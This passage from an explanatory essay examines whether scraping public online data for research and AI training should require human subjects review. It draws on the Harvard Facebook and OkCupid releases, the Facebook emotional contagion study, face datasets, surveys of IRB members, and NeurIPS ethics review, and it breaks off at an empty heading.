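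The closest thing to an update is an NIH proposal in the Federal Register (2025), which was open for comment until March 2026. It would require NIH-funded researchers to use access controls when they share certain kinds of data about people, including images of faces, precise locations and personal health data. They could share such data openly if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement allowed it. For other kinds of data, institutions would have to consider whether they could sufficiently reduce the possibility of re-identification. The proposal does not reinterpret "identifiable", and its revised rules for genomic data keep the existing test, under which repository staff and later users must not be able to readily ascertain participants' identities.

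## Why do data ethics scholars say the exemptions fail people?

Data ethics scholars object that regulators treat public data as if it were harmless. In their view, people who post something publicly have not agreed to every later use of it, and researchers can do harm by combining facts that anyone could look up. The harm can also reach people who posted nothing. Most of the cases these scholars rely on are older than today's foundation models. In several, an ethics committee had approved the project, so it is less clear that more committees would solve the problem.

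### Public does not mean free to use

In March 2006, a team led by the sociologist Jason Kaufman began downloading the Facebook profiles of all 1,640 first-year students at a college. Facebook and the college had agreed to this, but nobody told the students. The team repeated the download each year until 2009 and added the college's housing records. The National Science Foundation, which helped pay for the project, required the team to share its data. In September 2008, the team released the first year's profiles without names, describing the source only as an anonymous university in the northeastern United States.

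In *But the data is already public*, privacy scholar Michael Zimmer (2010) describes how he worked out within days that the university was Harvard, without opening the data. The public codebook gave the size of the class and listed a set of majors that only Harvard offered. It also showed that the data included just one student each from Wyoming, Montana and Delaware. Zimmer did not try to identify anyone, but a person who knew which student came from Wyoming could have found that student's recorded politics and sexual interests.

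Kaufman compared the project to sitting in a public square and taking notes on the people there. Zimmer replied that an observer in a square sees whoever walks past and learns little about them, while Kaufman's team had a list of names and followed the whole class for four years. Some profiles may not have been public, because the research assistants apparently belonged to Harvard's Facebook network and could open profiles that students had closed to everyone outside it.

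Harvard's IRB had approved the project. According to Kaufman, the university accepted it "because we don't actually talk to students." That is a poor reason, since the Common Rule can count a study as human subjects research even if researchers never contact the subjects.

*Harvard Researchers Accused of Breaching Students' Privacy* (Parry, 2011) reports that no student seems to have been harmed. A reporter easily traced one of three students from Utah. The student thought the researchers should have told the class, mainly because the assistants might have had special access, but she was not worried about her own data, since she never put anything on Facebook that she would mind an employer or her grandmother seeing. Zimmer thinks that looking for this kind of harm misses the point. He favors a theory of privacy based on dignity, which holds that taking someone's information out of the setting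 where they shared it and collecting it in a database wrongs them even if no harm follows.

The OkCupid release of 2016 had far fewer safeguards. Emil Kirkegaard, then a graduate student in Denmark, opened an account on the dating site and ran a scraper that copied nearly 70,000 profiles, including usernames, locations, sexual orientations, and answers to questions about drug use and infidelity. He posted the data online without consulting OkCupid, its users or an ethics committee. When someone asked on Twitter whether he had anonymized it, he replied, "No. Data is already public." He kept the usernames so that other researchers could add more details later.

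A researcher in the United States could probably have claimed the exemption for public data, since anyone could register for the site and the exemption lets researchers keep names.

Zimmer (2018) judges the OkCupid release by contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. In Nissenbaum's nine-step method, a reviewer first describes the new practice and its setting, including who sends and receives the information and on what conditions. A departure from the setting's norms counts against the practice but does not settle the matter. The reviewer then considers how the practice affects freedom, fairness and the distribution of power, and whether it serves the setting's purposes. People on a dating site disclose their preferences to possible partners, who are disclosing theirs. Zimmer concluded that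 Kirkegaard had disrupted those norms and brought the users no benefit.

The method gives a less certain answer for Jo, the forum user from the first section. Members of her forum describe their illness to others who have it. A company that copies their posts to build a chatbot is not part of that exchange, so it departs from the norm. But if the chatbot helped people with Crohn's disease, it would serve the forum's purpose, and careful reviewers could disagree about whether that was enough to justify the departure. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) thought it premature to announce solutions to the privacy threats from big data.

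The best reply to Zimmer is that many people do write for the public. Alexander Halavais, a communications scholar, told Parry that he saw studying Twitter as similar to studying newspapers. Zimmer partly agrees, writing that a rule against ever quoting tweets could be paternalistic toward people who had carefully composed a public statement. Under contextual integrity, then, some scraping is acceptable, but researchers must treat a columnist's blog differently from a support group, and a crawler that copies both in the same way does not.

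### Risk depends on what researchers do with the data

Someone who thinks Jo gave up her privacy by posting might still worry about what researchers do with the post. In *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?*, Metcalf and Crawford argue that the Common Rule's criteria rest on the assumption that risk depends on the kind of data and how researchers get it, "not what is done with the data after it is obtained." They grant that this may once have been reasonable. But people analyze big data to learn new things from existing records, and regulators have assumed in advance that nothing learned from public records could create a new risk.

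Metcalf and Crawford's leading example is a 2016 study of Banksy, a British artist who keeps his name secret. A newspaper had already named a man it believed to be Banksy. Researchers searched electoral rolls for the man's and his wife's former addresses, and added places where he had probably gone to school and played football. They compared these places with the locations of Banksy's artworks, using a technique that police developed for serial crimes, and reported that the results supported the newspaper's claim. They investigated no other candidates. In an ethical note, they wrote that they respected the man's privacy and so had "only used data in the public domain." Metcalf and Crawford find it hard to see how tracking a man and his family so closely could be respectful.

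They also describe a dataset of 173 million New York taxi rides, from which people inferred things that no single ride showed. The city's taxi commission had disguised the drivers' medallion numbers, but others quickly reversed this and could work out what each driver earned. One analyst combined the rides with other public information to follow celebrities and to predict where strip club customers lived. Another looked for drivers who stopped at Muslim prayer times and guessed that they were devout.

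Metcalf and Crawford trace the problem to the rule's origins in medicine. A doctor who enrolls a patient in a study no longer acts only in that patient's interest, so the rules mark the point where treatment becomes research. Data science has no such point, because companies constantly experiment on the systems they run. Researchers in the fields it grew out of, such as statistics and computer science, also saw themselves as studying systems rather than people. As a result, Metcalf and Crawford say, data science produces research about humans that doesn't count as human-subjects research.

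These scholars were writing while the government was considering the 2015 proposal to exclude public data from the rule entirely. They liked its aim of matching oversight to risk. But the government acknowledged in the proposal that new techniques could identify people in unforeseen ways, and the exclusion would have removed any formal point at which someone could ask whether a given project did so. The proposal also relied on a list of privacy safeguards that nobody had written yet. The departments later dropped the exclusion, but the main criticism still applies, because researchers can qualify for the exemption by showing where the data came from, however they plan to use it.

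Metcalf and Crawford call for a theory of "data subjectivity" rather than a new definition of a human subject. The theory would explain who counts as a subject when researchers never meet the people in their data, and what the researchers owe them. The answer would depend on each project's methods and possible consequences. Metcalf and Crawford ask whether a prediction about someone might count as an intervention in that person's life, and whether joining public records creates a new kind of data. The current definition of a human subject partly answers the second question because it includes the word "generates." But the theory is mostly a plan for future work, and a regulator could not yet write a rule from it.

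A National Academies panel took nearly the opposite view in 2014, according to the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society's *Human-Subjects Protections and Big Data*. The panel wanted to free research from review if anyone could get the information, the people it described had no reasonable belief that it revealed their private behavior, and the investigators had no contact with them. It thought IRBs were inconsistent and judged risks by intuition.

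Metcalf and Crawford stress that the harms of data analysis are extremely hard to foresee, but this is also a problem for their own argument, because a committee that meets before the research starts has to foresee them. Halavais collected tweets about protests at a Group of 20 summit in Pittsburgh. Police then arrested people for using Twitter to help protesters avoid officers, and one of the main people in his study deleted their account, unaware that researchers had kept copies of the tweets. Halavais doubted that an IRB would have predicted this any better than he did. The Banksy researchers say they did go through an independent ethics board. Prediction is harder still with a foundation model, since even the developer does not know everything people will use it for.

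### People were not asked, and many object

In July 2016, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed Twitter users about research on their tweets, recruiting them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In 2018 they published the answers of 268 respondents who mainly used public accounts. About 61 percent had not known that researchers sometimes use tweets, and 65 percent thought researchers should not be able to do so without permission. But only 14 percent said they would refuse if a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, while 53 percent said they would agree and the rest said it would depend.

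Discomfort varied widely with the circumstances. The table gives the share of people who would be somewhat or very uncomfortable if a study used one of their tweets in each way.

| What the researchers did | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| Never informed the person | 67% |
| Used a public tweet that the person had later deleted | 64% |
| Quoted the tweet with the person's username | 56% |
| Analyzed it along with a few dozen others | 47% |
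| Analyzed it along with millions of others | 21% |
| Had a computer program analyze it, with no human reading it | 17% |

Pretraining uses people's posts without telling them, so a critic of AI training could cite the top of this table. But it also mixes each post with a vast number of others that nobody reads, so a developer could cite the bottom. The survey also predates chatbots that can imitate the people they learned from, so its respondents probably had in mind something more like a statistical study. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), a paper about using language models in place of interviewees, cites the survey and argues that researchers should also consider the autonomy of the people whose data produced the models.

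Opposition is much stronger in newer surveys specifically about AI. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) report that 90 percent of 212 members of the public opposed training on public data without explicit consent, and 4 percent supported it. Among 76 people who worked on AI in universities or companies, 64 percent opposed it and 31 percent supported it. The respondents, mostly Europeans, came from email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so they do not represent any country's population. Loakman and Lin also treat the question as one about copyright, and some respondents may have been thinking more about artists' incomes than about privacy.

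In a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, 7 percent wanted the company to train AI on their personal data, according to noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), and 66 percent said they did not, according to MLex's *Meta’s AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025). The privacy group noyb, which argues that Meta's training breaks European law, commissioned the survey, but a slanted question probably does not explain a gap this wide.

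People often find out that their data was used to train AI when it is too late to do much about it. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which sorts complaints about AI on social media into types of harm, quotes a user who had just learned that an AI company had been training on a platform's posts for two years. Hamburg's data protection authority told Meta users that nobody can currently remove the influence of training data from a model, so an objection affects only future training.

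These surveys show that people want to be asked, but not that research without consent is always wrong. In 1979 the sociologist Troy Duster and colleagues gave the example of a field study of racial discrimination in housing. If the researchers had needed the landlords' consent, the landlords would have known to hide their discrimination. A consent rule for training data would raise similar problems for a lab that wanted to train a hate speech filter on posts by people who write hate speech. Copying those posts without permission is much easier to defend than copying Jo's.

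### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

The best-known dispute about missing consent concerned an experiment rather than scraping. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. It hid some emotionally positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another, then counted the emotional words in their own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, and people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words. The largest effect was a change of about a tenth of a percentage point in the share of positive or negative words, or 0.02 standard deviations.

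Facebook published the results in 2014 with two social scientists from Cornell University. Metcalf, Keller and boyd write in *Perspectives on Big Data, Ethics, and Society* that the anger that followed was largely because users had not directly agreed to take part. Facebook's defenders first pointed to its terms of service, but Zimmer notes in *Research Ethics in the Big Data Era* that the data policy in force during the experiment did not mention research.

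The Common Rule did not require Facebook to seek review, and the company does not appear to have obtained an independent review. The journal's editor said Cornell's IRB had cleared Jeff Hancock's part in the study because Facebook's data already existed when he was invited to analyze it. Kaushik and colleagues later described a similar loophole, in which researchers avoid review by dividing a project.

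Michelle Meyer, a legal scholar, defended experiments of this kind. Facebook's usual feed might also have affected people's moods, and nobody had agreed to that either. She argued that people tend to scrutinize the change a company tests but take for granted the version it already uses. Metcalf and Crawford agree that the existing rules suit such tests badly, but conclude that data science needs its own enforceable norms. Social Science Space's *on the ethics of facebook and drawing the right conclusions* (2014) draws the opposite lesson from the case, that most university social science is over-regulated.

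### Harm to groups and to people outside the data

IRBs protect the subjects of a study and are not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of its findings. Metcalf and colleagues object that a law that addresses only individual harm makes damage to communities hard to notice. They also worry about "networked harms," in which data about some people leads to discrimination against others.

Metcalf and Crawford cite a study from Brazil that matched a financial institution's records with Twitter profiles. It found that people with similar access to credit tended to be connected, and suggested that lenders could use those connections to judge applicants. A lender could then reject someone because of their friends' finances, even if that person's own records were never in the study.

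Jo's forum could have a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains a model on the members' posts, and the model learns to recognize signs of Crohn's disease in ordinary writing. An insurer could then use it on applicants who have never visited the forum. Deleting Jo's post would do almost nothing for those applicants, and Jo could not consent on their behalf. Safeguards that give rights only to the people in the data therefore do little to protect them.

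It can be hard to tell even who is in the data. Hamburg's data protection authority (2024) warned that Meta's AI training might affect people with no Meta account, because the company also buys data from others. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes that assemblies of users and non-users decide such matters together, and describes a scenario in which an assembly refuses to let companies train on old social media photographs. Zimmer discusses a simpler proposal from Katherine Carpenter and David Dittrich, who want review boards to ask whether research could harm humans instead of whether it has human subjects.

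### Face datasets

Some of the clearest AI cases involve collections of photographs. MegaFace, from the University of Washington, grew to more than four million Flickr photographs of about 670,000 people. Developers, including some that sold surveillance systems, used it to build and test face recognition. In 2019 the *New York Times* traced people in the dataset whose mother had posted pictures of them as children. That year IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million Flickr photographs with facial measurements and estimates of age and gender. IBM wanted to make face recognition fairer, but NBC News reported that the company had not asked the people in the pictures for permission.

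Both collections used photographs under Creative Commons licenses, which allow other people to reuse a picture. In a 2020 audit of large image datasets, Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu pointed out that such a license covers copyright and does not show that the person in the photograph consented. They also found racist and misogynistic slurs among the labels in Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that MIT then withdrew. In 2021, they and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined LAION-400M, a scraped set of 400 million captioned images, and found that innocent searches for women of some ethnicities returned pornography. A model trained on such material could demean women whose pictures were never in the dataset. More recent audits, such as the CommonPool audit in the previous section, have focused more on names and personal documents.

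In 2014, Duke University researchers with IRB approval for their project used eight cameras to film people walking on campus. They later published footage of more than 2,000 people as the MTMC dataset, to help developers build software that tracks a person across cameras. After press reports in 2019 linked the dataset to surveillance research in China, Duke said the team had breached its protocol. The IRB had approved filming in a defined indoor area and sharing the data on request, but the team had filmed outdoors and put the footage on an open website. Duke took the dataset down but could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

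The board's conditions were sensible, and if the team had followed them, far fewer people would have obtained the footage. But for years nobody seems to have checked whether the team was following them. The conditions also protected only the people on film, not people elsewhere whom better tracking software might expose to surveillance.

Groups can also lose if researchers do not collect data about them. Face recognition trained mostly on white men tends to make more mistakes with everyone else, and IBM was trying to correct this. A board that weighed group harm would also have to weigh group benefit and decide who could speak for the group. Some dark-skinned people would want face recognition to work equally well for them, while others would prefer that police not have it at all. This dispute is partly political, and a university committee has no special standing to settle it.

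### How far the arguments support human subjects review

The contrast between the Harvard and OkCupid releases is some evidence that IRB review helps. Harvard's IRB missed important problems, but the researchers it supervised removed names and made other scholars apply for access. Fewer than 20 had the data when the team stopped distributing it. For the OkCupid release, Kirkegaard consulted no one and published everything. Two cases prove little, and the teams might have behaved differently from each other even without review, but an IRB could at least have asked Kirkegaard why he needed usernames.

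Contextual integrity is therefore the strongest argument for human subjects review when a dataset comes from one identifiable setting. A reviewer can learn the norms of a dating site or a patients' forum, but nobody could learn the norms of every site in a web crawl. So for pretraining data, it would make more sense to set rules for whole types of site or to let communities refuse scraping.

Metcalf and Crawford's argument about later use supports reviewing what researchers plan to do, and they consider IRBs the best way to do this in universities. For industry, they suggest other kinds of review, such as internal committees guided by public principles. Their argument also implies that someone should keep monitoring a project after it starts. Duke's board had set conditions on release but had no way of knowing that the team had ignored them.

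The surveys support the case for IRBs less than critics might hope. Boards would probably waive consent for most such research, so Jo could be recognized as a human subject without hearing about it. If the complaint is that nobody asked her, a legal right to refuse would address it more directly, provided she could use it before training began.

Group harm is the weakest argument for review under the present rule, because boards couldn't act on it unless the rule changed. Even if it did, a board would see one project at a time, while the harm might come from a product that combines the work of many labs. A regulator that examines finished products seems better placed to deal with an insurer that screens applicants for Crohn's disease.

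*Untangling research and practice*, an essay on the Facebook experiment, argues that researchers focused on the lack of corporate review boards and consent procedures, and so missed what had upset people about both the study and Facebook's ordinary practices. It calls for an approach to ethics that covers corporate practices and research together. If a company copied Jo's account of her illness, she probably wouldn't feel better to learn that it wanted to build a product rather than do research.

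## What are the arguments against requiring human subjects review?

Opponents of human subjects review argue that people should be free to study what others have published, and that review would slow universities down while companies carried on as before. They also doubt that IRBs would review this research well. Most of these writers were writing about interviews, surveys or company experiments, so their arguments need some changes to apply to scraped data. Few of them deny that research can hurt people, and critics of scraping accept several of their points.

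### Freedom to study what people publish

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) objects to review on grounds of academic freedom. Its *Research on Human Subjects* (2006) objects that IRB members have to judge how important a colleague's findings might be, and must forbid the study if they think the risks are too great. The regulations provide no appeal. In one example, a campus IRB tried to deny a master's student her diploma because she had called newspaper executives without IRB approval to ask for printed material generally available to the public. The AAUP wanted to exempt surveys, interviews and observation in public places if the subjects were adults able to decide for themselves, even if researchers recorded names or asked about sensitive matters.

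Scraping open pages also passes the test that Edward Pattullo proposed during the dispute of 1979 to 1981. A crawler that copies a post by Jo, the forum user from the first section, does not deceive her, intrude on her person or withhold anything she needs. It is hard to see why a program should need permission to read a billion forum posts when a historian may read a thousand without it. Pattullo's test also gives a sensible result for r/ChangeMyView. The Zurich researchers would have needed approval because they deceived the forum's members, but OpenAI would not have, because it only copied old posts.

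Copying at scale gives Jo a little protection, since nobody is likely to notice her post among a billion others. But Pattullo and the AAUP were writing about adults who can make their own decisions, and a crawler cannot reliably detect whether a child wrote a page. Brown and colleagues recommend special precautions for sites with content by minors, because children are even less likely than adults to understand that researchers may use their posts.

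Copying also differs from reading in that it produces a file other people can search, combine and pass on. The AAUP thought each discipline's customs for storing data were enough to keep such material confidential. That may be true for sociologists with interview notes, but it is much less convincing for machine learning, where researchers often release datasets openly so that others can build on them. A rule could respect free inquiry by letting people read and analyze public pages without approval but requiring approval before they release a collection of them.

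Companies have a weaker claim to freedom of research than universities do. A developer that says pretraining is product development, not research, cannot easily invoke that freedom. According to Brown and colleagues, courts have generally not accepted free expression as a defense when website owners have sued over commercial scraping. Nobody has yet tested that defense for academic research.

### Objecting to the test but not the practice

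In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), Michelle Meyer, the legal scholar who defended Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, argues that people judge research more harshly than the ordinary practices it examines. Businesses, doctors and lawmakers constantly introduce new products and policies. Regulators demand evidence of safety for a few of these, such as drugs, but could not feasibly demand it for all, so responsible innovators should keep testing what they do. If giving everyone version A would be acceptable, and so would giving everyone version B, then randomly assigning people to A or B exposes nobody to anything unacceptable. Companies call this an A/B test. Meyer calls the tendency to find it more suspicious than an untested rollout the "A/B illusion."

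*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes 16 studies, with 5,873 participants, of how common this reaction is. In the first, each participant read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections from catheters and did one of three things: printed safety precautions on doctors' badges, put them on posters, or ran an experiment that randomly assigned patients to one method or the other. Participants rated how appropriate the decision was from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.93 for the badges and 4.35 for the posters, but 2.74 for the experiment.

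None of the descriptions mentioned asking the patients for consent. In the four experiments where the researchers analyzed participants' comments, 18 percent of those who read about a test complained that the people affected had not agreed to it or been told about it, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a policy. Health care workers reacted much as the general public did.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, objected to the statistics. They thought the test should be compared with each person's less favored policy, because someone who likes posters and dislikes badges has a good reason to dislike a test that gives half the patients badges. When they analyzed the data this way, the effect disappeared in all seven scenarios they checked. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the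 policies or treatments*, then had 1,955 people rate both policies and the test. In four of five scenarios, people rated the test below even the policy they liked less. About 24 percent objected to the test but to neither policy, while 37 percent ranked the test as the best option.

Researchers still disagree about how general people's aversion to experiments is. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reports seven replications with 5,200 participants. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, an exact copy of an original study reproduced the effect, but six versions with changed wording or setup did not. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replies that the six versions changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change mattered. *Aversion to pragmatic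 randomised controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues) surveyed 2,149 US clinicians and 2,909 laypeople about medical and public health trials. Depending on the scenario, 28 to 57 percent rated the trial lower than the option they liked less.

People's choices may also differ from their moral judgments. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about a program to help low-income households replace old refrigerators. Only 39 percent called a randomized test the most moral way to run it, but 72 percent of another group chose the test when their choice might decide what happened to 200 real households. That group could also earn money by predicting the results, which gave them an extra reason to want the information.

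A sizable minority, then, probably object to experiments as such, at least in some settings. That may explain part of the anger at Facebook, but it does not explain much of the anger about scraping. Meyer's argument assumes that people would have received A or B anyway, whereas Jo's post would not otherwise have ended up in a training set. The argument works better for evaluating a product that is already in use. A researcher who checks whether a company's chatbot repeats patients' posts adds little to the risk the company has already created. Even then, demanding more of the company would also remove the double standard. Meyer and colleagues themselves say it is often reasonable to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested practice.

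### The burden on auditors and public science

If regulators required review for research on public data but exempted companies that pay for their own research, the double standard would become law. A company could go on training chatbots on posts from patients' forums without review, while a federally funded university group would need approval to copy the same posts and check whether the chatbot repeated them. The audit of CommonPool described earlier might also have been delayed. Its auditors looked people up online to confirm that their résumés were real, and a review board applying a stricter rule could have called this re-identification.

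Review can be slow and expensive. The AAUP cites an observational study of treatment for substance abuse that needed approval from nine IRBs. Approval took nearly eighteen months and 17 percent of the budget, and the researchers said the changes the boards demanded had no discernible effect on the protection of subjects. If an AI audit took that long to approve, the developer might have replaced the model before the audit began. Since then, the 2017 revision of the Common Rule has generally required US studies at several sites to use a single IRB, and a board would probably need less time to review a study of stored posts than a study of patients. But even a delay of a few months matters if the product is already on sale.

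University researchers are also losing access to data that companies continue to collect. In 2023 Twitter announced it would end free academic access to its data interface. According to Brown and colleagues, comparable access would now cost roughly $500,000 a year. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public social media posts, less than three months before the 2024 US elections. Brown and colleagues expect these losses to lead more researchers to scrape data, so a new review requirement would affect more researchers.

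This objection is to an uneven rule, which lawmakers could make more even by covering private developers, as Maryland does for human subjects research in general, or by exempting audits that do not release the data or contact anyone in it. An exemption would need to define audits carefully, since developers might otherwise call their own data collection an audit. Nobody seems to have measured how much IRBs delay AI audits, so the burden may be smaller than opponents fear.

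### Consent and risk for millions of people

Nobody could ask everyone in a web crawl for consent, because most posts come without contact details and many describe someone other than the writer. Brown and colleagues note that even researchers who ask the owner of a social media account for consent may collect information about other people who appear in the owner's photographs or interact with the owner online.

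An institutional review board (IRB) could not weigh the risk to each person in a scraped dataset. If a crawl contained posts by 100 million people and a reviewer spent one second on each person, the review would take about 14 years of full-time work. IRB members already struggle with smaller projects. Those interviewed for *It's the Wild, Wild West* (2020) found it hard to pinpoint what direct harms the risks of digital research data might lead to.

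Boards would therefore routinely waive consent. Vogt and colleagues explain that boards customarily do this for low-risk medical trials that would otherwise be impracticable. Opponents could fairly question whether Jo benefits from weeks of review if the board then decides that nobody needs to contact her.

But IRBs usually judge risk from a study's plan and the kinds of people it will affect, not person by person. A board approves a drug trial before anyone knows which patients will enroll. For a scraping project, it could ask which sites the lab will copy, what it will filter out and who will receive the data. If the data are identifiable, the Common Rule also permits a waiver of consent only if the research would be impracticable without using them in identifiable form. A lab that trains a model to sort posts by symptom would have trouble showing that it needs usernames, but one that pretrains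 a general language model could make a better case, because names occur throughout ordinary text and the model has to learn how people use them.

These replies work best for projects with a limited set of sources. When a lab copies most of the web, an IRB would learn very little from a list of the sites. It would mainly have to examine the filtering software, and few IRB members could judge whether that software works.

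### How much boards disagree

Brown and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Jessica Vitak and colleagues as evidence that IRBs disagree on whether or how to review research with public online data. Zimmer and Chapman give more detail in a later survey, *Ethical Review Boards and Pervasive Data Research* (2020). They described eleven imaginary projects to members of US boards and asked how their own IRB would probably classify each one. They received 77 usable responses, but only 40 to 46 people answered for each project. The table shows the answers for five projects, rounded to the nearest percent.

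| Project | Not human subjects research | Exempt | Expedited review | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape newspaper comments to predict an election, against the site's terms | 28% | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Copy newspaper comments by hand to study individuals' political views, within the site's terms | 57% | 23% | 16% | 5% |
| Reuse another researcher's collection of tweets, with identities removed | 57% | 28% | 13% | 2% |
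| Scrape an open health forum and tweets to predict mental health conditions | 27% | 20% | 17% | 37% |
| Scrape dating profile photos through a fake account to predict sexual preference or behavior | 7% | 4% | 22% | 67% |

The health forum project closely resembles Jo's case. Nearly half the respondents thought it would be exempt or outside the rule, while more than a third thought it would go to the full board.

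In both newspaper projects, researchers collect public comments with usernames and tell nobody. In one, they scrape the comments to measure overall opinion. In the other, they copy comments by hand to study individuals, which seems more intrusive. Yet many more respondents expected the scraping project to get full review, most likely because it broke the newspaper's terms of service, which the Common Rule does not mention. Respondents cited the terms as a key factor even when they reached different conclusions about the scraping project.

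Many boards also lacked preparation. About 70 percent of respondents said their institution gave IRB members no training on the ethics of such data, and only a quarter thought their colleagues understood the technical side well. Nearly half thought their colleagues understood the ethics, so Zimmer and Chapman worry that some boards may be overconfident.

The survey was small and recorded predictions rather than actual decisions. It ran from November 2018 to July 2019, while institutions were switching to the revised Common Rule, so some respondents may have been thinking of the old version. Even so, timing alone is unlikely to explain differences this wide.

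Schrag and Townsend (2011) identify one cause of the problem, which is that IRBs mostly keep their reasoning to themselves. In 1973, the panel that investigated the Tuskegee study proposed publishing important IRB decisions so that standards could develop case by case, as in common law, but regulators did not adopt the idea. Zachary Schrag, the historian, also thinks boards face heavy penalties for allowing research that goes wrong but are rarely questioned for restricting research that would have been harmless.

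Inconsistent decisions by review boards harm the people in the data as well as researchers, because Jo's protection would depend on which university copied her forum. Published decisions and federal guidance could make review more consistent without abolishing it. Until then, it would be difficult to justify sending boards far more scraping projects.

### Attention for more dangerous research

The AAUP argues that exempting low-risk work would let IRBs concentrate on studies that could seriously hurt people. Some health department lawyers made the same argument in 1979. About a third of the respondents who told Zimmer and Chapman about their workload already reviewed more than 50 proposals a year that used this kind of data. If every student who downloaded a public dataset needed approval, boards might start treating approval as a formality and pay less attention when someone proposed to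 deceive people or experiment on patients.

The term "human subject" could also become less useful to researchers for identifying people who need particular care. If everyone in a web crawl is a subject, most people who have ever posted online are subjects of a great many studies, nearly all of which will do them no noticeable harm.

There is little direct evidence that expanding review would dilute it. Zurich's ethics committee did notice that the r/ChangeMyView experiment was unusual. The study went wrong because the researchers ignored advice that did not bind them, and a lighter workload for the committee would not have changed that. A narrow definition of human subjects research can also lose respect, for example if a harmless questionnaire needs paperwork while the release of 70,000 dating profiles does not. The risk of dilution depends mainly on how much work boards would gain. Covering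 all public data would add an enormous amount, but covering only releases of named, sensitive records would add much less.

### Objections to IRBs and objections to oversight

Most of these arguments are against review by IRBs in particular, so someone could accept them and still want a regulator to inspect datasets. The free inquiry argument is the main exception, because requiring a regulator's approval restricts a researcher as much as requiring a board's. But that argument is mainly against requiring permission in advance. Journalists don't need a license to publish, but people can sue them for libel, and a defender of free inquiry could accept similar penalties for a researcher who exposes someone's medical history.

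Some of the strongest critics of IRBs want other kinds of oversight. The AAUP suggested that a researcher's own department might approve projects without federal funding, at least those by students. For scraping, this would leave the decision to people who understand the technology but may share the researcher's habits. Schrag says that many supporters of ethical oversight object to how most US institutions carry it out. He prefers the approach of a Finnish advisory board, which concluded that a social science project needs ethics review only if it has one of six features, such as exposing people to exceptionally strong stimuli.

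Critics of scraping accept much of the practical case against IRBs. Michael Zimmer, who identified Harvard as the source of the Facebook dataset, also documented how unprepared boards are for this kind of research. In their work on scraping, he and his coauthors concede that consent may be exceptionally difficult to obtain. Metcalf and Crawford stress how hard it is to foresee harm and suggest other forms of review for industry. But Zimmer, Metcalf and Crawford do not accept that a project is harmless because its data are public.

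## What do AI conferences require of authors, and what has it achieved?

The main AI conferences ask authors about the ethics of their work, and several send papers that raise ethical concerns to a second group of reviewers. These reviewers have improved some papers and, very occasionally, stopped one. They have probably done less for people whose data researchers scraped, because the conferences' questions about human subjects mostly concern people researchers recruit or deal with directly.

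Conferences have some power over AI researchers, who publish much of their work at them. Even staff at companies outside the Common Rule must accept a conference's conditions to present there. Most of the published evidence comes from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that received 13,321 submissions in 2023.

### The broader impact statement

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a broader impact statement describing the possible effects of their work on society. According to the call for papers, quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, authors had to discuss good and bad outcomes, and the conference might reject research on ethical grounds, however good the science was. The organizers said a poor statement alone would not get a paper rejected.

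*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020) reports a survey in which more than 75 percent of authors who had submitted papers thought the statements played no part in the decision. Almost 90 percent found it unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate. These are authors' impressions, and reviewers may have read the statements carefully, but authors who expect no one to read their statements have little reason to think hard about them.

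Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues later read hundreds of the 2020 statements and categorized the consequences that authors described and their suggestions for reducing harm. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues also studied the statements. These studies can show which harms authors were willing to mention, but it is much harder to tell from the text whether writing a statement changed anyone's research, since most authors presumably wrote it after finishing their experiments. An author could also write a thoughtful statement about how a face recognition system might affect society without mentioning where the faces came from.

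### The checklist and the second reviewers

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement in 2021 and introduced a checklist. Authors attach it to the paper, answer each question with yes, no or N/A, and add a short justification. NeurIPS (2026) still expects authors to consider the possible harms of their work, but they can discuss them anywhere in the paper. A "no" is typically not a reason for rejection, and NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations. This encourages honesty, but it also lets authors admit to a problem without having to fix it.

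Ethics review began as a pilot in 2020. In 2026 it worked as follows.

1. A technical reviewer or area chair (the person who oversees a paper's reviewers) flags a paper. The review form has one box for "Improper research involving human subjects" and another for "Data privacy, copyright, and consent".
2. Ethics reviewers, each assigned up to five papers, assess the risks and recommend changes. The main period for this was two weeks in July.
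3. The authors read the comments and can reply.
4. The program committee takes the comments into account when it decides whether to accept the paper. Ethics reviewers cannot reject anything, but the program chairs can do so in extreme cases.

Having two boxes on the form matters for scraped data because a reviewer who worries about a dataset of forum posts would most naturally tick the one for privacy and consent, and nobody would then have to decide whether the people who wrote the posts are human subjects. NeurIPS told reviewers in its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* to consider whether people had consented to the collection of their data and whether its use could degrade or embarrass them.

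### A paper that used withdrawn data

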